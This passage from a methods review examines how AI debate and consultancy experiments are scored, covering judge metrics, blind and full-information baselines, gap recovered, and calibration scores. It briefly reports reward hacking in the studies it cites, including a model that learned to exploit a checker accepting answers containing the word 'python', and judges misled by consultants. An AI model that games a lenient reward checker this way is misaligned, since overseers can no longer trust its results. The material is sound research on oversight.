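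With the same models on mathematics, the spread between measures is much bigger, from 2.5 points of accuracy to 15.5 of macro-F1. When a judge rejects almost nothing, a few correct rejections can raise macro-F1 sharply. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and one judge accepts all 100, while a second rejects four of the 20 wrong solutions and one of the 80 right ones. The second judge scores 3 points higher on accuracy, 9 on balanced accuracy and 17 on macro-F1, although it still accepts 16 of the 20 wrong solutions. The mathematics judge's consultancy score of 0.535 suggests that something similar happened there.

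On code, debate's gain over consultancy also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a solution only with a concrete failing input, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions, the larger Qwen pairing's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. This reduced debate's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they consider 7.3 the more robust figure. With a stronger judge that used the same model as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 under the simpler one, though the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance.

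They suspect that the sceptical instructions made the judge reject correct solutions. But 82% of the judge's consultancy errors under the original prompt were false acceptances, so the two instructions that favoured accepting seem a more likely cause.

### What the critic changed

In one of the code problems, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. For n nodes, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. When the judge saw only the program, it traced the sample inputs, marked every check as passed and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then came up with a three-node test case that neither debater had mentioned, saw that the program failed it, and rejected the program.

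The gpt-oss judge did not use its critic in this way. On another problem, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special case for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Another model reviewed the gpt-oss judge's verdicts and found that 67% to 82% of the correct ones showed independent checking when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% did when there was one. The critic in this pairing was no better than the judge at telling right programs from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain by trusting it.

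### Does macro-F1 favour debate unfairly?

In the comments on the post, Julian Michael objected to the choice of macro-F1. Earlier debate experiments had even odds, so accuracy was good enough. Michael argued that macro-F1 gives a higher score to whichever judge gives more balanced verdicts, even if both judges are guessing. His example was a debate judge who accepts 50% of proposals at random and a consultancy judge who accepts 90% at random. He put their scores at 0.5 and 0.18, which would make debate look far better than consultancy.

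The second figure, 0.18, is too low. If half the proposals are correct, a judge who accepts 90% at random has an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.643 for correct proposals and 2 × 0.5 × 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.167 for incorrect ones, which average 0.405. The 0.18 may have come from taking the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1. The gap between the two guessing judges is therefore about 10 points instead of 32. The objection still holds, because 10 points is most of the size of the gains in dispute.

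Elasky and colleagues agreed that the preprint had this problem and ran two checks. For the larger Qwen models on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges who guessed at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so guessing accounts for about one point of debate's 14-point advantage. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, however often the judge accepts. Debate's advantage remained significant in all five pairings where they had reported one.

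The first check covers only judges with no skill, and a judge with some skill might still raise its macro-F1 by accepting fewer solutions. A calculation made for this report from the published error rates suggests that the consultancy judge would not have. If it had kept its Youden's J of 0.34 but accepted 79% of solutions instead of 86%, its macro-F1 would have fallen slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68. The gain on code therefore reflects better discrimination. Youden's J or balanced accuracy would still have been a better headline figure, since neither needs this extra check.

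Choosing a judge by macro-F1 can also give a different result from choosing by Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had the higher accuracy and macro-F1, but A had the higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49).

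Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different models break the rules. If one model's true violation rate is ten points higher than another's, a judge will on average measure a difference of 10 × (h − d) points, where h is the share of violations the judge flags and d is the share of harmless responses it flags. Judge A would measure a difference of about six points and judge B about five. Someone who had to check every flagged response by hand might reasonably prefer B.

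### When the verdict is the reward

When verdicts serve as rewards, a correct solution receives h on average and an incorrect one receives d, so Youden's J (h − d) is the average extra reward for being correct.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how a judge's Youden's J affects a common training method, assuming that the judge's errors are random. If J is positive, training gradually eliminates incorrect solutions. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, incorrect solutions come to dominate. A higher positive J mainly makes training faster, and a judge with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative, as predicted.

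This theory weights false acceptances and false rejections equally, but in practice false acceptances seem to do more damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that in the Python experiments, with Youden's J fixed at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 with no errors.

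The difference is much larger if the model can learn to cause the error. A model gains nothing when its correct solutions are rejected, but getting a wrong answer accepted can be an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem. In one arithmetic experiment in the review, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with that checker was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. This is a practical concern because, according to Gupta and Joshi, language models used as judges tend to err towards accepting.

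Some evidence weakens the case against false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on software tests that passed too many faulty programs, but still had a positive Youden's J, did not make those programs more common. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the two error rates separately and concluded that their design could not establish whether one type of error is generally preferable to the other. The case against false acceptances is therefore strongest for errors that a model can find and repeat.

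In debate, the critic may be rewarded for false rejections, as it was in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments. If a judge rejects nearly everything, h and d are both close to zero, and the solver gets almost no extra reward for being right.

Kenton and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that would detect a judge being fooled in either direction. They chose the Matthews coefficient because it uses all four cells of the table and is less affected than accuracy by the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. They defined reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training.

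Balanced accuracy would also meet those requirements, but the two measures treat a one-sided judge differently. If a is the share of solutions the judge accepts, the formulas in the table give

Matthews coefficient = Youden's J × √[q(1 − q)/(a(1 − a))]

At a given q and positive Youden's J, the coefficient is higher when the judge nearly always gives the same verdict. This explains why the coefficient rose from 0.24 to 0.36 when the Opus judge heard the consultant's defence, even though Youden's J stayed at about 0.25. After hearing the defence, the judge rejected far fewer solutions, but 14 of its 17 rejections were right, compared with 28 of 53 before.

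In the training runs without a critic, the judge accepted a growing share of solutions. If it already accepted more than half at the start, and the solver's accuracy changed only modestly, this rise alone would have increased the Matthews coefficient. The coefficient fell instead, so under those conditions the solver's extra reward for being correct must have shrunk by a larger proportion than the coefficient did.

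## Blind judges and fully informed judges as reference points

All the measures so far compare a judge's verdicts with an answer key. A judge who is right 76% of the time after a debate may have learned a lot from it, or may have already known most of the answers. Researchers therefore also measure the judge's accuracy without the debate and with access to all the information.

A *blind judge* sees only the question and the possible answers. If blind judges beat chance, either some answers are easy to guess or the judges already know the material. Michael and colleagues warned that model judges may have this prior knowledge, because the QuALITY stories are in the public domain and are probably in the models' training data. A *full-information judge* reads the whole text and answers directly. Its accuracy is a rough upper limit for a debate that shows the same judge only excerpts, although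 a debate could in principle do better by pointing out a passage the judge would have missed.

Khan and colleagues measured both references for model judges, but only the blind one for people.

| Judges | Blind | Consultancy | Debate | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |

The blind models scored 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so their score doesn't suggest that they had memorised the stories. Blind human judges scored 60%, which is a little surprising because the stories are obscure fiction. But their score comes from 480 judgments on only 24 questions, so a few guessable questions could explain it. People would average 60% if they guessed at random on 19 questions and nearly always got the other five right. The blind judges also answered different questions from those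 in the main test, because people remember stories they have already judged.

### How much of the gap a debate closes

The two references can be combined into one number, the *gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − blind accuracy) / (full-information accuracy − blind accuracy)

A protocol that leaves the judge no better than blind scores 0%, and one that works as well as reading the whole text scores 100%. For Khan and colleagues' model judges, using the unrounded 75.6% for debate, the results are:

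- Debate: (75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48) = 27.6/44.5 = 62%
- Consultancy: (54 − 48)/(92.5 − 48) = 6/44.5 = 13%

Their own figure for debate, on a set of 400 questions, is about 60%.

The share of the gap recovered can fall even when a protocol works as well as before. Khan and colleagues found that consultancy recovered less of the gap when the judge was a stronger model, but accuracy with consultancy hardly depended on the judge, while stronger judges did better with the full text. For example, if a judge scores 48% blind, 54% with consultancy and 70% with the full text, consultancy recovers 27% of the gap. If a better judge has the same blind and consultancy scores but reaches 92.5% with the full text, the figure drops to 13%. The consultant misleads both judges equally, and the figure drops only because the better judge gains more from the text.

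### Where to put the ceiling for people

For human judges, Khan and colleagues borrowed a ceiling from the creators of QuALITY, whose readers got 89% of the hard questions right when they had the text and unlimited time. They expected this to be too low for their own test. They had kept only questions that every one of those readers answered correctly, and their judges chose between two answers instead of four. A ceiling of 100% is probably too high, because a new group of readers would make some mistakes. The choice matters a good deal:

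| Assumed ceiling | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 62.1% | 96.6% | 34.5 points |
| 92.5% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 30.8 points |
| 100% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 25.0 points |

With the lowest ceiling, judging a debate looks almost as good as reading the story. With the highest, debate closes only 70% of the gap between blind and fully informed judges. The judgments are the same in every row, and debate always recovers 28/18, or about 1.56, times as much of the gap as consultancy. That ratio would change with a different floor: if blind judges had scored 50% instead of 60%, debate would have recovered only 1.36 times as much.

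The 92.5% in the middle row is the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated for their own experiment, and it matches the model judges' full-information score only by coincidence. The estimate is based on ratings by the debaters, who had read the stories. After each session, they rated the official answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct), with 3 meaning totally ambiguous. They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%, which leaves 87% where they thought the official answer was right. If an ideal judge gets all of those and half of the ambiguous ones right, the ceiling is 87% + 5% = 92%. The published 92.5% presumably reflects the unrounded shares.

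Judges of human debates were 84% accurate, 8.5 points below the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. Michael and colleagues say the true ceiling may be higher, because someone who disagrees with an official answer can sometimes still tell which answer the question's writer had in mind. Doubtful labels set this limit, so it would apply to any judge. The full-information score in Khan and colleagues' experiment also depends on how well one particular model reads a long story.

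Michael and colleagues had no blind judges, but their judges started out close to 50% confident in each answer on nearly every question, which suggests a floor of 50% accuracy. With that floor, human debate recovered 80% of the gap between blind and fully informed judges and human consultancy 56%, while GPT-4 debate recovered 66% and GPT-4 consultancy 71%. But people who feel completely unsure may still guess right more than half the time. With the 60% floor that Khan and colleagues measured, human debate drops to 74% and human consultancy to 43%.

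### Is a blind judge too easy to beat?

When the judge can't see the story, debaters help just by quoting it. A judge who receives a few relevant passages through any procedure should be more accurate than a blind judge, whether or not the arguments themselves help.

An experiment by Khan and colleagues makes this a serious objection. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates in which the debaters could only quote, could only argue, or could do both. The judge did best with quotations alone, much worse with both, and worst with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, apparently because prose gives the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Human judges also seem to favor quotations, since 81% of the 16 who filled in a survey said they relied mostly on them.

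A judge who reads only the quotations would therefore be a much harder reference to beat than a blind one. The debate can still be useful, since the two opponents choose which passages the judge sees. In these experiments, though, the debaters' choice of evidence seems to have helped the judge more than their arguments did.

Consultancy is a fairer comparison than a blind judge in this respect, because consultants also quote the story. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%. Judges were still more accurate after debates, so the amount of text shown can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy.

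Khan and colleagues chose hidden texts partly because debate had not worked without them. In earlier tests on ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself with nothing hidden. On nine of the ten, its accuracy was lower than with the best method of asking GPT-4 directly. Using a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters did not help either. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who sees everything can ignore the debate and work out the answer alone. They recommend comparing debate with consultancy when a text is hidden from the judge, and with the judge's unaided accuracy when the judge is just a weaker model.

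Kenton and colleagues made that second comparison in 2024, using nine tasks with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models of varying strength judged. On tasks with a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when judging blind. All four did better when they could read the text themselves than when they judged a debate.

On text tasks where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

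- Gemma 7B did better alone than with a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, did worse with a debate.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative cases, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. On questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

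They remain optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates, so a judge with some training in the task might do better. That is plausible, but it means these results measure the judge's lack of practice as well as the value of debate.

Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) found much the same in a smaller test on mathematics, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They took 100 grade-school problems and generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof for each. Seven models debated, with one turn each, and four models judged. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the blind judge. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate.

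The judges' preferences may help explain why. None of the four judges ranked GPT-4o higher than fifth among the seven debaters, and the GPT-4o judge ranked the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo first. If winning depends so little on mathematical ability, a judge won't learn much by following the winner.

Grade-school problems also leave little room for improvement, because a capable judge can solve most of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge, to widen the gap between debaters and judge. Other ways to widen it are to hide a text from the judge or to use a weaker model as the judge.

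When the judge can see everything the debaters see, there is no separate fully informed judge to serve as a ceiling. A sensible replacement is the stronger model's accuracy on the judge's task. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether the proposed answer was correct. Researchers can check this before running any debates. If the critic is no better than the judge, there is no difference in accuracy for debate to make up.

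### Using the judge's own earlier answer

A blind baseline usually comes from separate sessions. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards, and treated the first answer as equivalent to blind judging. The advantage is that the same person answers the same question twice, but people may stick to an answer once they have given it.

Their study, from October 2026, had 507 human judges in five conditions. In the two conditions that compare debate directly with consultancy, the results were:

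| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% | −10.0 points |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% | +8.9 points |
| Change | +16.3 points | −2.5 points | +18.8 points |

Debate's advantage over consultancy is about 19 points if we compare the changes in accuracy and 9 if we compare final accuracy. The two figures differ because the consultancy group was ten points more accurate before the sessions began. Since the sessions couldn't have caused that early lead, it must be due to who the judges were, which claims they saw, or luck. Part of it came from the make-up of the groups, as 60% of people in the consultancy group began with a true general belief about the topic, compared with 51% in the debate group.

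Final accuracy ignores the head start and so probably makes debate look worse than it was. The change scores subtract all of it, which probably makes debate look better, because a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. A fairer method is to compare people who started from the same answer. The published percentages give these counts:

| Answer before the session | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
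|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Across both groups, 46% of people were right at the start. If each group had started at that level and switched answers at the rates in the table, final accuracy would have been 60% with debate and 48% with consultancy, a 12-point advantage for debate.

The table also shows that debate had the advantage because it rarely talked people out of correct answers. Consultancy did this to many people, though it corrected mistaken people about as often as debate did. The paper's title gives a slightly different impression, that debate stands out for how well people correct themselves.

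In two other conditions of the same study, 232 people answered before and after reading a debate, and only then discussed it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. With this larger group, debate leads consultancy by 10 percentage points in final accuracy and 13 in change. The two leads are similar because the larger debate group's starting accuracy was much closer to the consultancy group's.

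An advantage of 10 to 13 points is therefore more believable than one of 19. With only 80 people in the consultancy group, even the smaller advantage could be due to chance. The evidence that debate improved on people's earlier answers is much stronger, since 58 people switched from wrong to right and only 25 from right to wrong.

In the remaining condition, Carro and colleagues asked 89 people about one claim before the debate and a different claim on the same topic afterwards. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, because this final accuracy is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the same question twice. But the 95% interval for the difference between these two final accuracies is wide, from −15 to +13 points. Accuracy before the debate is also a poor reference point here, because one claim may be harder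 than the other.

### Model judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues ran the same before-and-after test on model judges. In one version the models answered normally, and in the other they had implanted beliefs, half true and half false. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Answering normally | With implanted beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
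| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three small open models also judged debates without implanted beliefs. All three became less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of chance.

Most of the larger models already knew the facts, so debate could add little. The gap recovered takes this into account, but it can make a small gain look large. With a ceiling of 100%, GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 points closes 37% of its gap, while the 92 people's gain of 16.3 points closes only 28% of theirs. The measure also becomes unstable when a judge starts near the ceiling. Gemini 3 Flash recovered 43% of the gap if the ceiling is 100%, but 74% if it is 97%. A ceiling slightly below 100% is possible because no domain expert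 checked the claims.

The gains with implanted beliefs are hard to interpret. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 32 points below the 92% accuracy it reached when answering normally, even though its ten-point improvement looks like the best result in the table. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from how a model balances those two instructions. For these judges, the answer before the debate measures how well the model followed a prompt, and a debate that corrects it may only have led the model to drop the role.

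Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not so weak that it can't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models may be too far behind. Human judges don't fit this pattern very well, because they presumably knew the least about the topics but still benefited from debate. Carro and colleagues call the explanation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap between judge and debaters.

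### A gap between two training methods

When Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate in 2026, they reported that debate recovered 45% of the gap. The calculation has the same form as before:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 = 45%

But all three numbers are the share of mathematics problems that a trained model solved at its best point in training. The lower reference is a model trained on the judge's approval without a critic, and the upper one is a model trained on the answer key. The formula doesn't include any judge's accuracy, so this 45% isn't comparable with the 62% for Khan and colleagues' model judges, and the difference doesn't show that debate had become less effective.

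The 45% is also much less precise, because the two references are only 4.67 points apart. Each point of accuracy therefore changes the share of the gap recovered by 21 points. In the experiment with model judges and hidden stories, a point of accuracy changed it by about two points. If debate's peak accuracy had been 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered 23% of the gap.

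Comparing the models at their peaks probably understates the practical benefit of debate, because the model trained without a critic got worse after its peak. Suppose it had fallen to 65% while the debate-trained model stayed at 74% and the model trained on the answer key stayed at 77%. Debate would then have recovered 9 of the 12 points between the other two models, or 75% of the gap.

The judge's own score on the problems, 66.7%, is more comparable to the blind judge's score in the earlier experiments. If it is used as the lower reference, debate training recovered 76% of the gap. The published figure of 45% is more useful to a developer who has already decided to train on a judge's approval and wants to know whether to add a critic.

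## Scoring the judge's confidence with log loss and Brier scores

Blind accuracy, full-information accuracy and the gap between them depend only on whether each verdict is right or wrong. A correct verdict gets the same credit at 51% confidence as at 99%, and a wrong one gets the same penalty. But confidence matters to anyone acting on the verdicts. An overseer would probably check a 51% verdict by hand and accept a 99% verdict unchecked, so mistakes made at 99% would cause most of the harm.

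Two standard scores take confidence into account. Both depend on p, the probability that the judge gives to the answer labelled correct.

The *log score* is log₂ p, where p is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer. It is 0 when p is 100%, −1 at 50% and −2 at 25%, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero. *Log loss* is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Both are measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2.

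The *Brier score* is (1 − p)². It runs from 0, the best score, to 1, the worst. Some researchers add up the squared errors on both answers, which doubles every score.

A judge who says 50% every time has a log loss of one bit and a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the right answers are. A judge who scores worse than this would have done better by saying 50% every time.

### Why honest reporting pays

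Suppose a judge believes that answer A is correct with probability b, and states the probability x. The judge expects an average log score of

b·log₂ x + (1 − b)·log₂(1 − x)

The slope of this expression is proportional to b/x − (1 − b)/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below b, zero at x = b and negative above it. The best report is therefore b itself. For the Brier score, the expected value is

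b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x² = (x − b)² + b(1 − b)

The term b(1 − b) comes from the judge's real uncertainty and stays the same whatever the judge reports. Reporting a probability x other than b adds (x − b)² to the expected Brier score. Both log loss and the Brier score are *strictly proper*, meaning that only an honest report gives the best expected score.

Some natural alternatives don't have this property. If a judge earned p, the expected reward would be b·x + (1 − b)(1 − x), which rises with x whenever b is above one half, so a judge who was 60% sure should say 100%. The average probability on the true answer, used earlier as a counterpart to judge accuracy, is this same linear score. It works for describing the results of a set of sessions, but a judge rewarded with it would learn to exaggerate. Accuracy doesn't encourage honesty either, since a judge who is 60% sure loses nothing by saying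 99%.

### A judge who is right 80% of the time

The judge in each row states the same confidence in every session. Accuracy is 80% because the judge favours the correct answer in 80% of sessions, except in the first row, where the judge expresses no preference.

| Stated confidence | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.250 |
| 80% | −0.72 | 0.160 |
| 95% | −0.92 | 0.183 |
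| 99% | −1.34 | 0.196 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0.200 |

Both scores are best when the judge reports 80% confidence, but log loss penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. At 99%, the log score is −0.0145 bits for a correct verdict and −6.64 bits for a wrong one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.0145) + 0.2 × (−6.64) = −1.34, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%. The Brier score at 99% is still better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because the penalty for a single mistake can never exceed 1.

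A judge who always says 99% has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat one who always says 50% on log score, but only 74.5% of the time to beat it on Brier score.

### What a cap on confidence does

Khan and colleagues limited human judges to confidences between 5% and 95%. Under those limits, the judge in the Pashkov debate would have had to stop at 95% instead of 99%. The largest log-score penalty for one wrong verdict would fall from 6.64 bits to 4.32 bits. The judge in the table who wants to say 99% would score −0.92 instead of −1.34, moving from worse than a constant 50% to better.

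A cap can also change which of two judges scores better. A cautious judge who is right 65% of the time and always says 65% has an average log score of −0.93. Without a cap, that easily beats the overconfident judge, who is right 80% of the time but says 99%. With the cap, the overconfident judge wins narrowly. The overconfident judge has the better Brier score either way, at 0.196 without the cap and 0.183 with it, against 0.228 for the cautious judge.

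Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores with debate than with consultancy. The cap changes Brier scores very little, but anyone recalculating the results as log loss would need to mention it, because it would hide the difference between a judge who was fairly sure and one who was certain.

Model judges had no such limit. For GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B as its next word. In 25% of cases, the model reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places but was more than 98% confident both times. One of those two verdicts must be wrong. If the model is exactly 98% confident in each, the pair has an average log loss of 2.84 bits and an average Brier score of 0.48. Averaging the two probabilities for the same answer before scoring gives 50%, which has a log loss of one bit and a Brier score of 0.25. A paper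 that reports log loss for a model judge should therefore state whether it averaged before or after scoring.

### A log score with a charge for each round

Michael and colleagues used the log score during their experiment as well as afterwards. At the end of a session, the judge received

log₂ p − 0.05 × t

where t is the number of times the judge had chosen to continue. Before submitting, judges could see what they would score if either answer turned out to be correct. They earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but leaderboards ranked them by their averages.

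When a judge submits a final probability, t is already fixed, so the penalty affects when to stop but not what to report. Michael and colleagues prove that the rule remains strictly proper. They also say that judges have no reason to misstate their beliefs to the debaters in earlier rounds, but this seems too strong. Only the final probability is scored, and the debaters can see the earlier ones, so a judge could pretend to be unsure to draw out more evidence.

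The researchers chose a penalty of 0.05 per round because a judge at 90% would come out ahead even if another round raised confidence by only two points. An honest judge's expected score does rise from −0.47 at 90% to −0.40 at 92%, but a judge who expects to end up at 92% on average should already be saying 92%. A judge at 90% can expect only to move up or down by an unknown amount. If the next round is equally likely to lead to 97.5% or 82.5%, it raises the expected score by almost exactly 0.05 bits, before the penalty. The penalty therefore discouraged more rounds than the researchers' example suggests. This may partly explain why judges often stopped early, including after a single round in 25% of the human debates they got wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that judging another round also took time and effort.

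Each debater's reward was the log of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. With a length penalty, a debater who expected to lose could have gained by making a worse argument and losing sooner.

### Mostly right, but with a score near −1

The average judge scored −0.89 in human debate, −1.24 in human consultancy, −1.20 in GPT-4 debate and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancy. Michael and colleagues note that in the last three settings the average judge would have done better by flipping a coin at the start, for a score of −1. The table adds back the penalty for extra rounds to show how much it lowered the scores. We assume one penalty per round. If the first round had no penalty, every score without the penalty is 0.05 lower.

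| Setting | Average score | Average rounds | Charge | Log score without the charge | Log score for always stating the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | 2.7 | 0.14 | −0.75 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | 4.0 | 0.20 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | −1.20 | 3.8 | 0.19 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | −1.16 | 4.2 | 0.21 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

The last three settings score below −1 mostly because of the length penalty, but without it they still score only about −1. Human debate gained about a quarter of a bit, where a judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one bit. Its lead over human consultancy is 0.35 with the penalty and 0.29 without it, so less than a fifth of the lead comes from debates being shorter.

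Michael and colleagues also calculated the information gained per round, using the log of the ratio between the judge's final and initial probabilities on the correct answer. It was 0.09 bits in human debate, 0.01 in both kinds of consultancy and 0.00 in GPT-4 debate. The gain is negative when the judge moves away from the correct answer, so a drop from 50% to 25% is a gain of minus one bit. The figure for human consultancy is slightly positive, whereas the table implies a slight loss. Averaging a rate over sessions of different lengths could produce a discrepancy of this size.

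Judges were right in 74% to 80% of these sessions, yet by this measure they learned almost nothing. The last column of the table shows what they lost. A judge who was right 80% of the time and said 80% every time would have scored −0.72, and one who also knew which verdicts were less likely to be right would have scored higher. In the three settings near −1, the real judges fell short of this standard by 0.21 to 0.25 bits.

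Confident mistakes are the likely reason. Compared with saying 50%, a correct verdict at 99% gains 0.99 bits and a wrong one loses 5.64, so a judge needs almost six correct verdicts at 99% to make up for one mistake at 99%. If a judge in ten consultancies is right eight times at 90%, wrong once at 90% and wrong once at 99%, the average log score is −1.12, and the mistake at 99% accounts for more than half of the total loss.

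The verdicts themselves still contained information. Someone who sees only a verdict, and knows that such verdicts are right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct, learns 0.28 bits about the answer. The GPT-4 consultancy judges' stated probabilities gained them about 0.05 bits, so a reader could have learned more by using their verdicts and ignoring their stated confidence.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

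The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* already held opinions about the topic, COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited 68 of them. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. They answered true or false with a confidence from 0 to 100, questioned two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The study includes 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The last column below gives the Brier score of a judge who has the same accuracy and always states that accuracy as their confidence.

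| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Before the sessions, both groups were right more than 60% of the time, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Debate lowered the score to 0.231, slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy raised it to 0.335, which is much worse.

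Consultancy lowered judges' accuracy by only 1.4 points, but their Brier scores worsened considerably over the same sessions. At the end, debate judges were 10 points more accurate than consultancy judges, and their Brier score was better by 0.104. If every judge had given their group's true accuracy as their confidence, the Brier gap would have been only 0.03. The other 0.07 comes from differences in how well judges matched their confidence to whether their answers were correct.

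The published breakdown suggests how this happened. Its percentages imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Consultancy also made some judges surer of their mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

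The comparison with 0.25 is less secure than the comparison between debate and consultancy, because a confidence rating is not quite a probability. With two possible answers, nobody should choose "true" while thinking it only 20% likely, so a rating of 20 must mean something like "not very sure". The researchers do classify ratings from 0 to 40 as low confidence. But their calibration plots compare the ratings directly with accuracy, which suggests that the Brier scores treat 20 as a probability of 20%. If so, a judge who gives a rating of 20 and is right 60% of the time scores 0.40. If ratings from 0 to 100 instead stood for probabilities from 50% to 100%, a rating of 20 would mean 60%, and the same judge would score 0.24. Some of the excess over 0.25 may therefore come from treating the ratings as probabilities.

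Carro and colleagues used a similar scale in 2026, from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so their ratings would need the same kind of conversion before scoring. Michael and colleagues avoided this conversion by asking for a probability on each answer.

The choice of judges may also have improved debate's results. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges began the debates and the consultancies with similar accuracy and Brier scores, so the selected judges probably didn't know more about the claims. They may still have been better at weighing evidence, and they had more practice.

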